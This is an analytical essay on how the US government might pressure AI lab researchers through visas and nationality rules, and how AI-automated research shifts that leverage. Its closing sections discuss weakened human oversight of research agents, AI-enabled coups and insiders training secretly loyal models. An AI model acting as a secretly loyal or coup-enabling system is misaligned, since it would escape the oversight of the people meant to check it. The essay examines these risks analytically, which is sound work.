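|---|---|
| They do not feel safe as academic researchers | 72% |
| They worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| They have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
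| They want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have had one) | 45% |
| They are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| They feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| They want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent pointed to government investigations and almost as many to anti-Asian hate and violence. Thirty-seven percent gave the answer that comes closest to describing leverage, a worry that the American or Chinese government might target their family, friends or colleagues over something they said or did.

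These figures probably overstate the fear. The survey was done for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened people had more reason to answer it. Xie and colleagues warn that this self-selection and respondents' wish to give acceptable answers would both exaggerate the programme's harm. The survey also had no comparison group of other scientists.

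Scientists' actions were less dramatic than their statements. Xie and colleagues traced scientists' affiliations through more than 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was about four to five times its 2005 to 2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. But the number had been rising long before the China Initiative, and those who returned were still a very small share of the total. The study also cites a 28 percent fall in Asian American scientists' applications to the National Science Foundation from 2011 to 2020, compared with 17 percent for all scientists, but much of that fall may have come before the initiative began.

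The survey is still good evidence that prosecuting a few people frightened many others, including some whom the government could not deport. One respondent, a US citizen, said he had given up his university post because of the anti-Chinese atmosphere. The survey cannot show how many of these scientists would have done what an official asked, because it had no question about that. A professor can also avoid the government by not applying for grants, whereas a researcher on an H-1B has to keep applying to it.

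Newer evidence about visa and green-card holders comes from the lawsuits over the deportation of students and scholars. At the Boston trial in July 2025, Nadje Al-Ali, a German professor at Brown University with a green card, testified that she had cancelled research travel and dropped a planned article. The article was a feminist critique of Hamas, an organization the US government also opposes. People who don't know which speech is safe may stay silent even when officials would have welcomed their views. The testimony describes actual changes in behavior, but the plaintiffs chose their witnesses, so it does not establish how common such changes are.

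### The researchers' own bargaining power

Leading AI researchers have far more bargaining power than most visa holders. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition between laboratories in 2025 drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading researchers can also change employers easily. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that in one month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic.

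OpenAI's staff have used this power to influence its politics. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that at a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to clarify the company's links with the group. On June 1 OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group, although one of the group's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder". Brockman later dropped a plan to give another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, credits the staff with his reversal.

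According to Curi, researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Its executives also had political reasons to change course, since the public was turning against AI and some regulation looked inevitable. The staff probably made a difference, but it is hard to know how much.

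Curi writes that any deal between a laboratory and the government now also has to satisfy the laboratory's top scientists. Researchers reportedly complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. If officials believe that researchers are blocking deals, they have a reason to pressure the researchers directly instead of the company.

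A researcher's bargaining power helps her much less against the government than against her employer, because no laboratory can give her a green card. Her power at work is also limited. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi does not report their immigration status, but dismissal from an H-1B job also starts the 60-day grace period. Arguing with an employer is therefore riskier for a visa holder, even if the government does nothing.

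Visa holders also cannot use money in politics as their colleagues do, because federal law bars foreigners without green cards from giving to election campaigns. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that five Anthropic employees gave $2.2 million to Public First, a political group that has backed supporters of AI regulation. Another 45 gave $254,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress.

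### Open letters and anonymous signatures

In July 2026, employees of the frontier laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the ability to slow AI development deliberately. thezvi, who praises the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that it asked for groundwork rather than an immediate slowdown. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures as of July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By the next day the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

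Signers could stay anonymous, and 267 of the 1,134 did. In the 70 public comments, no one cited immigration status as a reason for withholding a name. But only five of those comments came from anonymous signers, and someone who withheld their name because of a visa would have little reason to say so. One Anthropic employee signed by name and began a comment with "As a foreign national".

This letter was also fairly safe to sign. It asked the government for help without accusing anyone. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division had signed it, and thezvi quotes an OpenAI statement supporting its aim.

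An earlier letter carried more risk. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers verified signers' employment but let them stay anonymous. About half of the first 450 or so signers withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. That was roughly twice the share in July.

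People may well have been more careful because this letter opposed the government. But it also criticized what their own employers were negotiating, so many may have feared their managers more than immigration officers. We can't tell from either letter how many visa holders wanted to sign but didn't.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that a third group of technology workers wanted Google, Microsoft and Amazon to disclose their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agencies. An H-1B worker who signed that demand by name would have been criticizing the department that decides her petitions.

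The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic also led some people to speak up. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 employees eventually signed the February letter. In March, more than 30 employees of rival laboratories filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the dispute. An official who openly threatened one researcher might therefore unite her colleagues, including citizens who have much less to lose.

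Researchers can also speak to journalists anonymously. In November more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models that were hard to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. But witnesses at a public hearing normally give their names, so a committee may have to question people on visas in private.

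### What a company can do

| What the company does | What it helps against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for immigration lawyers | Mistakes in paperwork, detention and deportation cases | Visa refusals and revocations while the employee is abroad |
| Sponsors green cards early | The six-year H-1B limit, a later PERM suspension and, eventually, dependence on one job | Long queues for people born in India or China, and deportation on foreign-policy grounds |
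| Moves staff to London, Zurich or Canada | US visa refusals, detention and deportation | Export controls, and pressure from the employee's home country |
| Separates teams by nationality | A sudden licence requirement for foreign staff | Every immigration threat, plus the risk of discrimination claims |
| Lobbies the government | Fees and rules that affect many companies | Quiet action against one person |

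An employee's lawyer should work for the employee, even if the company pays. Officials may hint that a company's other problems would go away if it dismissed an outspoken researcher, and the company's own lawyers might reasonably advise it to agree. An independent lawyer can also prepare a petition for release in advance, ready to file before ICE moves a detained employee elsewhere.

Chris Thomas, an immigration lawyer in Denver, told Maglione and Caldwell that even corporate clients who are confident they comply with the law worry that the government will charge them anyway. Some would rather move the work abroad.

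Sponsoring an employee for a green card early costs a laboratory little and secures the employee's place in the queue. In December 2025 the government also began taking applications for a "gold card", which offers permanent residence to an employee whose company makes a $2 million gift, a small sum compared with a top researcher's pay. But the card draws on the same limited supply of green cards, so an Indian engineer may still have to wait, and she also needs official approval.

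Moving abroad is the surest protection against American immigration officials. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and in Zurich. After a year abroad, an employee may be able to return on an L-1 visa, which is for transfers within a company and has no lottery, but a consular officer would still have to approve it. A green-card holder who stays away too long can lose the card.

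A move abroad can create a need for an export licence. An engineer with a green card can see controlled training code in San Francisco without a licence. If she moves to London, sending her the same code is an export to Britain, even if she still works for the same company. Letting a Chinese citizen without a green card see the code in London can count as a further export to China. Most laboratory work currently needs no licence, so this is usually a minor problem. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign persons everywhere, so moving the company's foreign researchers to Zurich beforehand would have made no difference.

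Separating teams by nationality would protect a company from an order like that, because a team of citizens and green-card holders could keep working. But it would slow work the rest of the time, for example if four of the ten people who best understand a model could not discuss it with the other six. A company would do better to limit access to weights and code by job and keep an accurate record of who is exempt from export controls, so that it could obey a sudden order without locking out exempt staff.

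Lobbying works best against rules that many companies dislike. Industry objections reportedly kept a general ban on foreign staff out of the president's June order on AI. Lobbying for one researcher is more awkward. A chief executive who calls an official about her delayed visa may get it approved, but he then owes the official a favor, which gives the government some of the leverage the company was trying to avoid.

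### Where researchers can go

Yash Sharma, the Google software engineer who was afraid to travel on his H-1B, plans to leave the United States for Britain in December 2026. According to Maglione and Caldwell, he has no job there, but his Global Talent visa lets him look for one after he arrives. Holders can usually apply to settle permanently after three to five years. Sharma called the United States a "golden prison". The midterm elections did not alter his plan to leave, because he does not expect the law to change.

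He is one engineer, and nothing in the report shows that he worked on a frontier model. Swapnil Deshpande, an Indian data analyst in New York who described similar worries, has not left. Broader figures suggest that the larger loss may be among people who never come. The Institute of International Education estimates that 15 percent fewer new foreign students started at US universities in autumn 2026. Participation in OPT, the work permission for graduates, fell by 6 percent, its first decline in five years. Laboratories hire many of their junior researchers from this group, so they may not notice the shortage for several years.

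Other governments have been trying to attract these people:

- Britain announced a £54 million fund in June 2025 to bring in leading researchers and their teams.
- Canada offered 10,000 work permits to H-1B holders in July 2023 and reached the limit within two days. In November 2025 it promised them a faster route.
- The European Union announced €500 million in May 2025 to attract researchers over three years.
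- China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreign science and technology graduates, who do not need an employer to sponsor them.

Most of this money is for universities, and it is small by the standards of AI companies. Europe's €500 million would cover only a few of the largest pay packages that Curi describes. A secure visa in a city where a frontier laboratory already has an office is more useful to a frontier researcher, and London and Zurich can both provide that. Chinese citizens do not need a visa to go home, but they may later need permission to leave again.

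An engineer who moves from Google in California to Google in London is a smaller loss to the United States than one who joins DeepSeek, because she still works for an American company. But Britain collects her income tax and may benefit if she later founds a company there.

### Delays and political costs

The US government uses the laboratories' models, so barring foreign staff from working on them can slow the government's own projects. If a model has 500 engineers and the government bars 100 of them for three months, the company loses 25 person-years of work on that model, and agencies may wait longer for repairs and improvements. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the safeguards on Fable 5, but the June order kept any foreign employee who worked on those safeguards from testing a repair on the model.

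State pressure on AI companies has drawn political criticism, but the criticism has not changed much. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported swift opposition to the June restrictions, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic the next day. The department had already been negotiating with the company for two weeks, so the criticism may have had little to do with the decision.

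In November the Democrats won control of Congress, and President Trump acknowledged that his administration might have been "too tough" in deporting people who had jobs. But that month he also made Stephen Miller, who has long wanted less immigration of every kind, his chief of staff. Maglione and Caldwell expect the Democrats to find it hard to reverse the changes to skilled visas.

### Whether these costs make the threats empty

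AI researchers have good reason to doubt a threat to exclude all of them from the United States, because carrying it out would also harm the country. If a laboratory has 200 researchers on temporary visas, expelling them all would damage an industry the government wants to lead and send some of them to competitors abroad. Companies, investors and the Pentagon would all have reason to object.

The argument is much weaker when applied to one person. If an official quietly delays a researcher's visa and she agrees to stop criticizing the government, the country loses nothing easy to measure. If she refuses and moves to Toronto, the laboratory still has its other 199 researchers. Her value can protect her only if she is one of the few people whose departure would delay a model.

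Even then, the official who makes the threat may not face the consequences. The officials who drove Qian Xuesen out in 1955 did not have to answer for China's missile programme a decade later. China risks less when it stops a researcher at the border, because she keeps working there.

Threatening individuals harms the state more when other people find out. The China Initiative frightened far more scientists than it investigated. If even a small fraction of those who thought about leaving do so, the United States will lose many more scientists than the initiative investigated.

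A government has to choose between keeping a threat secret and letting it become public. A secret threat carries little risk for the government but influences only the person who receives it and perhaps her employer. If the threat is public, it may silence hundreds of others, but it also gives them a reason to leave and gives lawyers evidence to use in court. A researcher can make a secret threat riskier for the government by telling her colleagues or a journalist, but officials may then carry it out.

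## What happens to this leverage when AI does the research

Threatening a researcher puts pressure on her company only if the company needs her. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the company might let the government bar or deport her and carry on much as before. No frontier laboratory appears able to do that yet, but AI systems are quickly taking over research work, which is changing which employees a laboratory most needs to keep.

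### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where humans play none. "Leads" is AL4, meaning that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

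Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, when agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) succeeded at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of them.

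By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

Outsiders have examined only Anthropic in any depth. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing its staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration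 to AI but considers that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's conclusion that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

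### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads METR's findings as a sign that, if the trend simply continues, AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

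Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the most careful reason for doubt. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing power. Their answer depends on three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent:

- how much training methods improve when research effort rises
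- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when training methods improve

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors is more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that, for this to happen, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual increase at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, which implies a product of about 0.6. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the increase per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

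Another objection is that research by AI may become less efficient as companies do more of it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents will produce more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

Even if the acceleration did become self-sustaining, a laboratory might still need its researchers, because Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as requiring a constant amount of human labour rather than none. A laboratory could reach that point with 1,000 researchers and still slow down badly if it lost 400 of them.

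### What a laboratory would lose

If a government removed some of a laboratory's researchers, how much the laboratory slowed down would depend on how well AI could replace them. For example, suppose a laboratory's research output is H^a × A^(1−a), where H is human research labour, A is AI labour, and a is the weight of human labour, between 0 and 1. If the government removes 40 percent of H and A stays the same, output falls to 0.6^a times its previous level.

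| Assumption | Output lost | Extra AI labour needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (AI contributes nothing) | 40% | No amount is enough |
| a = 0.3 | 14% | 24% |
| a = 0.1 | 5% | 6% |
| Each unit of AI work needs a fixed amount of human work | 40% | No amount is enough |

Nobody has measured the weight *a*. In this formula, it equals the share of its budget that a company would spend on people if it divided the budget efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest that *a* is near 0.3. But that estimate is from 2024, and much of the other two-thirds was spent on chips rather than on AI that does research.

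The last row of the table uses a different formula, in which AI cannot replace people at all. If an agent needs an hour of human direction for every six hours of work, a laboratory that loses 40 percent of its human hours has to leave 40 percent of its agents idle. Kwa, a METR researcher, has applied similar reasoning to programming. If half of the work behind each piece of code is something AI cannot speed up, such as deciding what to build, even instant coding could at most double output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

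Some evidence supports each formula. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, so buying more agents would not make up for lost staff. The Decoder reports that human code review has also become a bottleneck at the company. But Anthropic's engineers submit about five times as much code as they did six months earlier, so each piece of code must take less human work than before, unless much of the new code is worthless.

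Research today probably falls somewhere between the two formulas. A weight of 0.1 on human labour is hard to believe for now, because it would mean that a laboratory could lose 99 percent of that labour and still produce 63 percent of its research.

A company that lost supervisors could also maintain its output by giving each agent less supervision. If 100 engineers each direct six agents and the government removes 40 of the engineers, the remaining 60 can direct ten agents each. The research might hardly slow down, but each engineer would have less time to notice when an agent did something dangerous. State pressure on staff could then make a laboratory less safe while giving the state little more control over it.

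### Fewer people, with more depending on each

NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior people have already fallen from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires since early 2025, while the company tripled in size in a year. In an April survey, around a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. These figures come from a study by Anthropic's economists and two outside researchers.

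Immigration officials have the most leverage over people early in their careers, so this trend would gradually reduce the share of staff they can threaten. A laboratory that needs fewer recruits could also choose only people who don't need a visa. But it would lose some of the best candidates, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic still describes talent in its prospectus as "one of our most important advantages".

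The employees who remain become harder to replace. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Others control the model weights or hold the credentials that let agents use the company's computers. People could keep all of these powers even if AI wrote all of a laboratory's code.

A few people can do some of these jobs for a very large number of agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any time in August. Mint reports that the system monitoring them flagged about 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and passed only about 50 of the most serious cases to humans. If the company takes safety seriously, losing the few people who understand those cases could force it to slow down all its agents.

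The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. An official who wanted to put pressure on such a company would need to identify only a few people. If 12 of the 100 could approve a training run and three of those held temporary visas, a delay to one visa could matter more than a hundred delays do now. The company could protect itself by training deputies and requiring approval from any two of the 12 rather than from one named person. Giving more people access to model weights would also protect it, but would make the weights easier to steal.

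Rules on who may use a model could do more damage than visa rules. A researcher whose immigration status is threatened can keep directing AI agents until she has to leave, but one barred from a model because of her nationality cannot direct agents that run on it. The June 2026 order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its two newest models in this way. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, so a similar order now would idle much more than the employees' own labour unless colleagues who were citizens or green-card holders could take over their agents.

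### How fast the state and the laboratory can act

| What the state does | When the researcher stops work | What the company can do first |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts access to a model | Within hours | Almost nothing, unless it prepared in advance |
| Deports her | After weeks at the very least and usually months, though detention stops her at once | Hand over her work or, if she is free to travel, move her abroad |
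| Drafts her | After a year or more in peacetime, since Congress must act first | Train replacements or automate some of the work |

OpenAI has published a rare measurement of how fast a laboratory can reassign work. On August 7, it restricted Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop.

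The figures are for computing power rather than people, and they do not show whether the substitute work was as valuable. A chip can switch to another experiment immediately, whereas a new supervisor has to learn what the last one was trying to do. She might pick up a routine project from the agents' records in days, but she might need months to acquire the judgement of someone who had led three training runs.

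When AI speeds up research, a state gains more leverage from restrictions that take effect suddenly than from those that researchers' employers can see coming. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month absence sets research back as much as a six-month absence did before. But a company that expects to lose an engineer in a year has time to automate part of her job. A government that wanted to keep its leverage would therefore rely more on sudden restrictions, or target the chips and electricity that the AI systems need instead of the staff.

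### Staff who can refuse or report misuse

People who work at a laboratory can refuse to help misuse its models, and they can tell others about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. AI systems that obeyed a head of state or a chief executive could do much of the work that such people do now.

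*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that governments serve citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this incentive would weaken if AI did the work, even if nobody planned a coup.

Leverage over a laboratory's remaining staff would make the danger worse. Suppose an agency wants a model without its usual refusals to monitor political opponents. If the job takes 200 engineers, officials have to persuade or replace many of them, and somebody will probably talk to a journalist. If AI does the engineering and any two of five managers can approve the release, officials who already have one willing manager need only one more, and they might pressure one who is waiting for a visa.

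The company could use the same weakness. A chief executive who wanted to hide a dangerous model could threaten to dismiss an engineer on an H-1B who objected. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". An employee on an H-1B would find it much harder to resign and speak out.

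The danger may be smaller than this, or staff may be a poor safeguard against it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations take decades to adopt powerful technologies fully, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, armies and ministries will need human cooperation for a long time, even if AI laboratories need much less of it. Rapid changes inside the laboratories are only limited evidence against their argument, because software companies can automate coding much more easily than a government can replace its police.

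Staff can also be the source of the misuse. Davidson and colleagues warn that insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and better vetting might catch such people. Voters never chose the engineers who refuse to work on a weapon, which is a good argument against letting employees decide defense policy, but it does not justify using their visas to stop them from objecting or resigning.

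AI systems might refuse as well. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, partly because AI may replace the people who would once have refused. This could work better than relying on frightened employees, since officials cannot use immigration status to pressure a model. But whoever controls the training can try to make the model comply, so the protection still depends on the people with access to the weights.

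Outsiders also depend on those people for information. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence about automated research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. METR relied partly on staff interviews for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Employees who feared for their visas might have been less frank with METR.

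Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators would not depend on Anthropic for their jobs, so they could report misuse by the company more safely than its staff can. Those from abroad would still need US government permission to live and work in the country.
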